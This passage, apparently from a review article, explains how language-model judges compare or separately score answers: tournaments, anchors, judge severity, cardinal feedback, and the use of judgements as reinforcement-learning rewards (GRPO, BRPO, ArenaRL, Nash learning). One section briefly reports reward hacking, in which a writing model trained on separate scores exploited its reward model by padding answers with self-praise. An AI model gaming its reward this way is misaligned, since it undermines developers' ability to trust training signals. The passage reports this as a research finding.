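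Buvanesh and colleagues did this with 128 candidates per problem. They priced every token the models read or wrote, and let each method spend up to the cost of scoring every candidate three times. Besides repeated separate scoring and V1, they tested a simple method of their own called SCORPIO. It shuffles the candidates, splits them into groups of four, and has the judge score the four candidates in each group together. One round takes 32 calls, and each new round uses new groups. A candidate's final score is the average of its scores across rounds, which limits the effect of any one wrong judgement.

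On HMMT and a set of puzzles, SCORPIO beat the next-best method's peak accuracy by 2 to 7 points and matched that peak at 17 to 41 per cent lower cost. On LiveCodeBench, all three methods reached similar peaks, so V1's large lead over separate scoring on programming problems did not reappear when separate scoring could use its budget to score each option repeatedly. Separate scoring even did better in Landesberg's small test at a matched text budget, described earlier.

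The researchers also examined the kinds of mistake that remain. For a correct and an incorrect solution, let *p* be the chance that the final scores fail to put the correct one ahead. They split this into

*p* = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first part is the squared *bias* and the second is the *variance*. If *p* is 0.5, each part is 0.25. If the judge gets the pair wrong every time, the error is all bias. Repetition mainly reduces the variance. After 20 rounds of SCORPIO, bias accounted for 66 to 87 per cent of the ranking error.

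Showing the judge other solutions can reduce this bias. One HMMT problem asks for the smallest product of three positive numbers. The answer is 1/576, but 67 of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 solutions wrongly assumed that each number was greater than 1 and so gave 576. One of these solutions received 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 runs when scored alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 runs when scored in random groups of four. In one of those groups, another solution gave 1/576, and the judge checked which answer was possible and found the false assumption. On LiveCodeBench, however, groups of eight produced more bias than smaller groups.

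It is less clear which candidates to compare with each other. Singh and colleagues found that V1 scored 76.3 per cent on LiveCodeBench and random pairing scored 72.5 per cent, a difference of five problems. Buvanesh and colleagues found that V1's pairing of closely matched candidates gave less consistent rankings than random pairing, probably because similar solutions are harder to tell apart. But they also found that V1 had lower bias than SCORPIO on LiveCodeBench. Results for the pivot tournament also vary. Kwok and colleagues report that it beat V1 with fewer comparisons when choosing among 20 attempts at computer tasks. In Buvanesh and colleagues' tests, SCORPIO beat the pivot tournament by 8 points on HMMT and matched it on LiveCodeBench for about two thirds of the cost.

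Changing the judge made a bigger difference than most of these choices. After 20 rounds of SCORPIO, Qwen3.5-4B picked a correct solution from its own candidates 67.6 per cent of the time on HMMT and 57.0 per cent on LiveCodeBench. When GPT-OSS-20B judged the same candidates, the figures rose to 75.0 and 71.6 per cent. The test matched the number of rounds, not the cost, though GPT-OSS-20B was also cheaper per token at the prices the researchers used.

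## What comparisons do not tell: level and strength

Comparisons leave out the *level* of quality, which is whether an answer is good enough to use. A tournament always produces a winner, even when every solution is wrong, and the verdicts could be the same if every solution were correct and some were just neater. A list of winners also leaves out *strength*, which is how much better one answer is than another.

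### Good enough, or only better

Fitting Bradley–Terry scores doesn't recover the level, since adding the same constant to every score fits the comparisons equally well. This rarely matters if the developer has to show one of the answers, but it does if the chatbot could decline to answer. For example, following the safer of two explanations of how to mix cleaning products may still produce a toxic gas.

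Level also matters for tracking progress. Suppose chatbot X beats chatbot Y in 60 per cent of comparisons, and a year later both have improved by the same amount. X still wins 60 per cent, so the new comparisons don't show the improvement. If the developer kept the old version of X, comparing it with the new one would reveal it, but not whether either version is good enough for a hospital to use.

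### The same comparisons, opposite best policies

The strength of a preference matters when training improves a model's response to one prompt but worsens its response to another, as often happens. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 validation examples while they trained a language model on comparisons. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

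Two policies (versions of a chatbot) might differ in their answers to only two prompts. Policy 1 gives a better answer to a question about a medicine's safe dose, and policy 2 writes a better birthday message. A health service and a greeting-card company agree on which answer is better in each case, but they disagree on how much each improvement matters.

| Developer | Value of policy 1's lead on the dose | Value of policy 2's lead on the message | Better policy |
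|---|---|---|---|
| Health service | 100 | 0.2 | Policy 1 |
| Greeting-card company | 1 | 5 | Policy 2 |

Both developers record one win for each policy. A training method that receives only these verdicts gets the same input from both developers, so it must choose the same policy for both and will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more verdicts on the two prompts doesn't help. Whitfill and Slocum use this argument to prove that no method can always find the best policy from comparisons alone.

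Counting wins can also favour the wrong model. In another of their examples, one model avoids a serious medical error, worth 100, and a second model has better style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three prompts, but the first is better by 99.6 in total.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often people choose one answer over another measures how reliably they notice a difference, not how much it matters. They are responding to the objection that the Bradley–Terry model already estimates strength, because a larger score gap makes a win more likely. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model would assign similar gaps to both pairs. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't record how often people would choose each answer.

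### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum argue that alignment therefore needs *cardinal* feedback, which measures how much better one answer is than another, as well as *ordinal* feedback, which shows only which is better. They asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. Money has the advantage that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a rating of 5 needn't mean five times as much as a rating of 1. The annotators labelled more than 25,000 pairs and said that naming an amount took 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing the better answer.

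If an annotator would pay *w* to move from answer a to answer b, training minimises

(*s*(b) − *s*(a) − *w*)².

Cardinal feedback doesn't require separate scoring. The annotators saw both answers, and the labels measure only differences, so the method recovers the strength of a preference but not the level of either answer. This is enough for choosing between policies, because a constant added to all the scores for one prompt adds the same amount to every policy's total.

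The researchers first tested the idea on pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could also say which policy they preferred overall. They compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, with a cardinal version that used the amounts. In 401 trials, the cardinal version favoured the policy annotators preferred 90.3 per cent of the time, and ordinary DPO did so 83.3 per cent of the time. The two methods chose differently in only 48 trials, so knowing which responses won was usually enough.

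They then trained two versions of a chatbot on the full dataset, one cardinal and one using ordinary DPO. Both favoured the preferred answer in about 51 per cent of held-out pairs. Weighting each pair by the amount the annotators would pay raised the figures to 56.7 per cent for the cardinal version and 52.8 per cent for ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO did better on differences of style, at 66.7 per cent against 55.6 per cent. Both chatbots were still weak on Arena-Hard, where the cardinal version won 5.9 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 and ordinary DPO won 3.8 per cent.

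These results support collecting strength of preference, but they don't settle how to measure it. The annotators named hypothetical amounts rather than spending their own money. The researchers then rescaled each annotator's amounts to have the same spread, which removes differences in how freely people name large sums but also any real differences in how much they care. They also cite the shape of the distribution of amounts as evidence against Bradley–Terry. This is less convincing, because Bradley–Terry assumes a particular kind of noise in choices, not a particular distribution of gaps across pairs.

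### Anchors of known quality

Comparing an answer with an anchor, a reference answer of known quality, can show how good the answer is. If examiners agree that one essay barely deserves to pass, an essay that reliably beats it should pass too. Comparing an answer with several anchors of different quality shows roughly where it falls between them.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, used a weak anchor (Ministral 3B), a medium one (Claude Haiku 3) and a strong one (Claude Opus 4.6) to help estimate how often a model answers questions correctly. Each benchmark had 500 questions, but the method received correct-or-incorrect labels for only 50, 100 or 200 of the model's answers. A judge compared the model's answer with each anchor's on all 500 questions, in both orders.

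With one anchor, the estimate is

accuracy on labelled questions − β × (win rate on labelled questions − win rate on all questions),

where β measures how closely accuracy follows the win rate. Suppose the model gets 70 per cent of the labelled questions right. It beats the anchor on 60 per cent of those questions but only 55 per cent of all 500, so the labelled questions were probably easier than average. If β is 0.8, the estimate falls to 70 − 0.8 × 5 = 66 per cent. A judge that always favours the model a little raises both win rates, so this bias cancels.

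The full method combines the three anchor comparisons with the judge's average score, the variation in its scores and the model's stated confidence. It estimates accuracy separately for different kinds of question, such as easy and hard ones. Its squared error was about 5.5 times smaller than with the labels alone. The method kept 42 to 52 per cent of its efficiency without the anchor comparisons, and 74 to 89 per cent without any one of the other types of information. The anchors supplied three of the six signals, which may explain part of the difference. The comparisons make the estimate more precise, but its level still comes from the correctness labels.

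A single anchor gives little information about models far above or below it. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 models as anchors, using more than 850,000 comparisons. The strongest, o3, beat all the others on about 500 of 750 prompts, so comparisons with it on those prompts could not show which of the others was better. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the ranking based on o3 had a Kendall's tau of 0.82 with the ranking based on every pair. The ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, had a tau of 0.96. Very weak anchors also did badly.

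A benchmark needs more prompts when some of them don't separate the models being compared. A standard test needs 617 prompts that separate two models to detect that one beats the other on 55 per cent of them. Only 45 per cent of prompts separated a typical pair of models when o3 was the anchor, so the benchmark would need about 1,370 prompts in total.

Level can also be uncertain because the anchors' own scores are uncertain. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) considers a case where people have compared older chatbots with each other, but only judge models have compared a new chatbot with the older ones. More verdicts from the judges place the new chatbot more precisely among the older ones, but only more human comparisons can remove the uncertainty in the human scale.

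### A scale of reactions to the news

With enough comparisons, a developer can build a fine-grained scale for something people find hard to rate. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with iNews, a dataset of British people's reactions to Facebook news posts. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how activated (arousal), in control (dominance) and positive (valence) they felt.

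The researchers gave judge models a screenshot of each post and a profile of the person, but not the rating. The judges compared two people's likely reactions to one post, or one person's likely reactions to two posts. Five judges voted on each comparison, and the researchers used Elo to turn the votes into a scale. The table shows how often each method put two reactions in the same order as the human ratings, with ties counting as half.

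| Method | Arousal | Dominance | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring, GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 70.6% | 75.5% |
| Direct scoring, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| Comparisons, GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Comparisons, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| Comparisons, five judges | 70.6% | 75.2% | 78.5% |

The five-judge scale beat direct scoring by 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points. Some of this lead comes from using more judges. When the same judge used both methods, the gain ranged from almost nothing to 4.2 points. Comparison also took far more work, with each judge making 232,009 comparisons for 4,926 reactions. Averaging repeated direct scores might have closed part of the gap, but the researchers didn't test this.

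The finished scale puts items in order, but its level is arbitrary. On a second dataset, about harmful requests, Shi and colleagues tried starting all the Elo ratings at 0, at 1,500 and at 3,000, and agreement with people was identical each time. To predict actual iNews ratings, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the order while reading one reaction at a time, then used 600 human ratings to set the thresholds between grades. Its average error for arousal was 0.75 points, compared with 0.89 for the best general-purpose model they tested. For valence, some general-purpose models did better.

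### Severe and lenient judges

Absolute scores have a level, but that level may reflect the judge's own standard. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

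The judges differed greatly in severity. On average, Llama 3.3 70B gave 30 points more than the human markers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 189 points fewer. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who checked only the correlation would have seen little difference between the judges.

A judge's severity can decide which essays pass. In a follow-up analysis outside the registered plan, Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600. Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges, wrongly failed 56 per cent of all the essays. Correcting its average severity with 100 human-marked essays reduced this to 10 per cent, but a further 16 per cent now wrongly passed. Over a quarter of the decisions were still wrong, because the judge also disagreed with people about which essays were better.

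A new version of a judge can make students' writing seem to have changed when it hasn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so a school that upgraded between two exams could have recorded a steep drop in writing skills. Re-marking 100 anchor essays with both versions removed the false drop on average. As few as 20 were usually enough to detect the larger version changes, but detecting a 19-point change took about 100.

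Sunkavalli could not show that severity changes which judge looks best. The registered test estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, removed it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by agreement with people before and after the removal. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but chance could explain every swap. The test could detect only swaps of about 0.11 or more on a version of Cohen's kappa, so smaller effects remain possible.

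A judge's severity can vary with the quality of the essay. On two of four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to human markers, so shifting every score by the same amount can't correct the error.

### Average scores or pairwise rankings of systems

People who build leaderboards face the same choice when they combine many results into one ranking. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, compared rankings based on average scores with Bradley–Terry rankings of the same systems. They had a reference answer for every example, so they counted a win for the system whose output was closer to it.

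Pairwise rankings can miss rare but serious failures. Suppose system A has an error of 1 on 95 examples and 100 on the other five, while system B has an error of 2 on all 100. A wins 95 of the 100 comparisons, but its average error is 5.95, compared with 2 for B. When Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5 per cent of some systems' outputs, those systems fell to near the bottom on two measures of average error. Their rankings barely changed under Bradley–Terry or under a third average measure, chrF, which scores overlapping runs of characters.

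Whether this is a fault depends on the use. A developer looking for a promising system to repair may want to ignore a few failures with an obvious cause, but a hospital choosing a system to give medical advice shouldn't ignore them. Levtsov and Ustalov recommend filtering out extreme cases or using several measures.

Comparisons can also reward overconfidence. If a comment is toxic, a classifier that gives it a toxicity probability of 1 beats one that gives 0.9, because 1 is closer to the right answer, even though both classify the comment correctly. On a dataset of toxic comments, the Bradley–Terry ranking of nine systems correlated at −0.23 with their ranking by accuracy. Rounding every output to 0 or 1 raised the correlation to 0.93 but turned 88 per cent of comparisons into ties.

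When outputs are rounded, the comparisons add no information beyond accuracy. System A's wins over B minus its losses equal the number of examples A gets right minus the number B gets right. Comparing only a random sample of pairs, as the researchers did, just adds noise. They find that average scores are more reliable for an overall ranking when a good measure exists, and that pairwise comparison is more useful when quality is hard to define, as in open-ended writing.

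## Comparisons and scores as training rewards

How high or low a judge scores overall matters less when a developer uses the scores to train a model by reinforcement learning, because the most common current methods subtract that overall level first.

### Rewards relative to the group

In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model in training writes a group of answers to one question, often 8 or 16. A judge, reward model or automatic check gives each answer a reward, and the algorithm converts the reward into an *advantage*:

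advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If a judge gives four answers 6, 7, 7 and 8, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A stricter judge who gives 3, 4, 4 and 5 produces the same advantages, because the group average and every score fall by the same three points. Being equally strict with every answer therefore has no effect on training, but a judge that favours length still teaches the model to write longer answers.

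When all four answers score 7, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Near-ties can be worse, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 7.1 give the last answer an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would get with scores of 2, 2, 2 and 10. If the extra tenth of a point is noise, it affects training as strongly as a real difference would.

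Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ArenaRL* that this becomes more likely as training goes on, because a model's answers become more alike as it improves. When they scored one group of answers repeatedly, an answer's score varied from run to run about as much as scores varied between answers.

Chance differences can still get full weight after switching to comparisons, because a ranking of four equally good answers has a first and a last place. Comparisons help only if they are more accurate than the differences between separate scores.

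### One group, three kinds of reward

Suppose a model writes answers A, B, C and D, and the judge prefers the one with the earlier letter in every pair. The simplest reward is the *win rate*, an answer's wins divided by its number of opponents. The win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Judging every pair takes six comparisons for four answers and 28 for eight.

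*Bootstrapped relative policy optimisation* (BRPO) takes less compute. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed it for creative writing. BRPO picks one answer from the group at random as a temporary reference. Answers that beat the reference get +1 and the others get −1, and BRPO uses these numbers directly as advantages. If B is the reference, A gets +1, while C and D get −1. If C is the reference, B gets +1.

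A's average reward across the three other answers that could serve as the reference is 1, B's is 0.33, C's is −0.33 and D's is −1. Each average is twice the answer's win rate, minus one. BRPO therefore estimates the all-pairs win rate from a single opponent, which takes far fewer comparisons but is noisier. The averages add up to zero, so the algorithm doesn't need to subtract a group average.

An unusually good or bad reference gives most answers the same reward. If A is the reference, all three other answers get −1, and the model learns nothing about which of them is better. BRPO therefore drops a question when too many answers get the same reward, which for 16 answers means at least 13.

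Rewards can also come from a knockout tournament. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer one point for each match it wins, repeats the tournament with new random draws, and rescales the total points to between 0 and 1. Suppose four answers, from best to worst, are A, B, C and D. If A meets B in the first round and C meets D, A finishes with two points, C with one and B with none, even though B is better than C. Repeating the tournament corrects this, because B reaches the final in two of the three possible draws.

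| Answer | Win rate | BRPO with B as reference | One knockout, A–B and C–D | Many knockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.67 | – | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.33 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Even after many repeats, the rewards differ from win rates. The knockout widens the gap between A and B and narrows the gap between B and C, so the model mainly learns to imitate its best answers.

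ArenaRL uses a seeded knockout to avoid unlucky draws. The model writes one answer by always choosing its most likely next word, and the judge compares every other answer with it. These results determine the seeding, and the top seed meets the bottom seed in the first round. The method then converts the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for first place to 0 for last. It takes 2*n* − 2 comparisons for *n* answers, which is the same number as comparing every pair in a group of four, but half as many in a group of eight.

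### First results in writing and planning

Jia and colleagues used two methods to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write. The first was BRPO, with a judge that read two answers together, wrote a critique and scored each answer. The second was GRPO, with a conventional reward model that scored each answer alone. Another reward model, trained on human preferences for the test prompts, graded the results. The model scored 1.23 before either training method, 2.83 after GRPO and 3.84 after BRPO.

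The model trained on separate scores had learned to exploit its reward model. Some of its early output was unreadable, and on average it added about seven times as much explanation and praise of its own work as the BRPO model did. It still scored higher than the BRPO model on the public benchmark WritingBench, 8.87 against 8.29.

The gap was smaller when both versions started from a model that had already been fine-tuned. The BRPO version scored 3.93 and the separate-scoring version 3.69. People compared 166 pairs of answers from these two models and judged 120 of them ties. They preferred BRPO's answer in 28 pairs and the other model's in 18, a difference that could be due to chance.

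The two versions also differed in the training algorithm, in whether the judge wrote a critique, and in the judge's training data, so this comparison isn't matched. The separate scorer was trained on about 200,000 preference pairs and the comparison judge on about 10,000. On the researchers' creative-writing test, the separate scorer picked the preferred text 64.7 per cent of the time and the comparison judge 57.5 per cent. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test may therefore be a poor guide to how easily a model in training can exploit that judge.

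Zhang and colleagues tested several tournament formats by training an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips with online tools. They used groups of eight answers and measured how often the trained model's plans beat reference plans.

| Reward | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| Each answer against one anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
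| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout and double elimination used the same number of comparisons, so neither had the advantage of making more. But with 250 test questions, a gap of two or three points could be due to chance.

In the main test, ArenaRL won 41.8 per cent of comparisons, while GRPO with separate scores won 16.4 per cent, no better than the model before reinforcement learning. On research reports, the figures were 64.3 and 25.2 per cent. These gaps don't isolate the effect of comparison, because the judging also differed in other ways. ArenaRL's judge read the model's reasoning and tool use and saw each pair in both orders, while the judge for the separate scores read only the final answer. ArenaRL also had a larger judging budget.

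A verdict of +1 or −1 also leaves out the judge's reasons. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the judge list the differences between two answers, turn them into weighted criteria, and mark each criterion from −2 to 2. The reward is the weighted average of these marks. If an answer is slightly better on accuracy (+1, weight 3) and much worse on clarity (−2, weight 1), its reward is (3 × 1 − 1 × 2) / 4 = 0.25. During training, the judge marks each answer against a reference from its own group, as in BRPO.

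The system also uses software to check each answer separately for requirements such as a word limit. These checks supply some of the information about absolute quality that comparisons leave out, because they can withhold the winner's reward if every answer in the group breaks the limit. The researchers report steady gains over a conventional reward model in training.

### A more controlled comparison

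Tournament-GRPO provides the most direct test of separate scores against comparisons. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research reports with web search. They varied only the method of turning the judge's output into rewards, and kept the same questions, 72-billion-parameter judge, eight answers per question and number of training steps.

GPT-4o wrote five to seven criteria for each question. In one version of separate scoring, the judge considered all the criteria and gave the report a single score. In another, it scored each criterion in a separate call. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, rescales each criterion's scores within the group before combining them, so that a criterion whose scores vary little still counts. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench after one and two passes through the training data.

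| Reward | Judge calls per question | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 32.1 | – |
| One overall score, GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Score per criterion, GRPO | 40–56 | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Score per criterion, GDPO | 40–56 | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over every pair | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
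| Four knockouts | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Eight knockouts | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |
| Groups of four, eight repeats | 24 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

In the last row, the judge reads four reports at once and picks two to advance. This method had the best result after the second pass, 4.4 points ahead of GDPO, the best method without a tournament.

That lead probably overstates the advantage of tournaments. The researchers tried ten tournament settings, with one training run each, and the scores varied unpredictably. Three knockouts gave the best result after the first pass and one of the worst after the second. The average of all ten settings was 47.1 after the first pass and 51.8 after the second, only about a point ahead of the best alternative each time.

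Comparisons have a clearer advantage over a single overall score. One knockout led the overall score by 4 points after the first pass and 18 after the second. The knockout uses seven judge calls and the overall score uses eight, but the knockout's judge reads 14 reports instead of eight. Four knockouts and the all-pairs win rate are more closely matched, since both use 28 calls on pairs of reports. They tied after the first pass, and the knockouts led by 4.5 points after the second.

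The experiment didn't match training time, and the runs with separate scores took 11.5 hours on average, compared with 59.7 hours for one knockout, 67.8 for three and 88.6 for every pair. A developer could use the time saved to average repeated scores, but the experiment didn't test this. GDPO's result shows that much of the weakness of separate scores can come from how the algorithm combines them.

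The gains didn't depend on using the same judge for training and testing. When a different model graded the reports after the first pass, models trained with one to four knockouts scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for comparing every pair and at most 33.5 for separate scoring. The differences were smaller on a set of professional health questions, where training with two knockouts scored 52.5, comparing every pair 51.7, and the best version of separate scoring 50.6.

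### Training on pairs, scoring alone

Some developers do the opposite and use comparisons only to train the reward model. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that reads one answer, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10. For each labelled pair, the judge scores both answers separately, four times each. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward of +1 if it is above the rejected answer's average and −1 otherwise. The rule is reversed for the rejected answer. If annotators called the preferred answer "much better", its score must exceed the rejected answer's average by more than one point to earn the +1.

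The main reason for this design is to reduce computation. To reward eight answers, IRPM makes eight calls, while one rival method compares each answer with four others, for 32 comparisons. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1, another comparison judge, but saved 61 hours when used to train a language model. A conventional Bradley–Terry reward model, which writes no critique, was faster still.

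IRPM, which scores each option alone, was almost as accurate as a judge that compares two. With 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, IRPM averaged 77.1 per cent on two benchmarks, the comparison judge 77.7 per cent and a Bradley–Terry model 71.6 per cent. Song and colleagues then tested smaller models, giving both kinds of judge the same number of attempts per pair during training, and the comparison judge was still ahead by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

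Song and colleagues also used several reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter language model that initially scored 47.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Training with one IRPM score per answer brought it to 54.0 per cent, above the result with the 32-comparison method. Training with four averaged scores per answer, which took as much judging compute as the comparison judges used, brought it to 56.6 per cent, also above the result with RM-R1. However, the reward models had learned from different data, so the form of the judgement may not explain the result.

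*Think Before You Score* makes a similar argument about the amount of judging required for image generation. Its groups contain up to 24 images, which need 24 separate scores or 276 comparisons. Using only some of the pairs makes an image's reward depend on which images it is compared with, as B's reward depended on its opponent under BRPO.

The same work warns that comparisons can give contradictory feedback. When the researchers reversed the order of two images, Qwen3.5-9B changed its preference in 54.7 per cent of pairs, and a much larger Qwen model did so in 25.5 per cent. A generator trained on such judgements could be rewarded for an image and later penalised for it when it is compared with the same alternative. But these judges had not been specially trained to compare. The judge in *Writing-Zero* initially had a strong preference for the second answer, but after training on pairs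 in both orders, it chose the first and second answers about equally often.

Both projects found that training such a scorer with the Bradley–Terry probability as the reward fails, because the reward keeps rising as the gap between two scores widens. Scores of 8 and 6 already put the answers in the right order and earn 0.88, but scores of 10 and 0 earn almost 1. In *Think Before You Score*, the preferred images' scores drifted up and the others drifted down. In IRPM, the scores became so unstable that training collapsed. Extreme scores would also bring back ties, since every good answer in a group would get a 10. A reward removes the incentive to widen the gap if it stops growing once the better answer's score is above the other answer's average, or the worse answer's score is below it.

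A wider spread of rewards doesn't guarantee better training. After 300 steps of training an image editor, the spread within a group had fallen by 15 per cent with the reward model from *Think Before You Score* and by 51 per cent with a rival model eight times its size. The finished editors had nearly equal scores on one benchmark, 4.52 and 4.51.

### Nash learning: a policy that no other policy beats

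All these methods try to raise a number attached to each answer. In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different goal, called *Nash learning from human feedback*. It uses a model that reads two answers and predicts how often people would prefer the first. Training then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In symbols, the policy π should maximise

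min over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where P is the chance that an answer drawn from π beats one drawn from the rival π′. The name comes from game theory, where a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies that no player can improve on alone.

If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer, and a good set of scores leads to the same choice. The two goals lead to different policies when preferences form a cycle. Suppose people choose A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 60 per cent and C over A 60 per cent. A has the highest average win rate, at 65 per cent, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison also ranks it first. But a policy that always gives C beats one that always gives A 60 per cent of the time.

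The equilibrium is a mixture that gives A one sixth of the time, B one sixth and C two thirds. Against a rival that always gives C, it wins

(1/6 × 0.4) + (1/6 × 0.6) + (2/3 × 0.5) = 0.5,

and it also wins exactly half the time against A or B. C dominates the mixture despite its average win rate of only 50 per cent.

The all-pairs win rate is closely related to this goal. In 2024 Gokul Swamy and colleagues proposed training a policy against itself. The policy samples several answers, the answers are compared with each other, and each answer's share of wins is its reward. When preferences form a cycle, a policy that always adapts to its latest version can move from A to C, then to B and back to A. The average over all the versions can approach the equilibrium even when the latest version does not. Munos and colleagues instead have the policy play against a blend of itself and the original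 model. They prove that the latest version converges if the game includes a penalty for moving too far from the original, and they tried the method on summarising text.

Cycles are rare in most data, so the equilibrium will often be close to what training on good scores would produce. Nash learning also inherits any bias in the preference model and, like other methods that count wins, doesn't account for how much each win matters.
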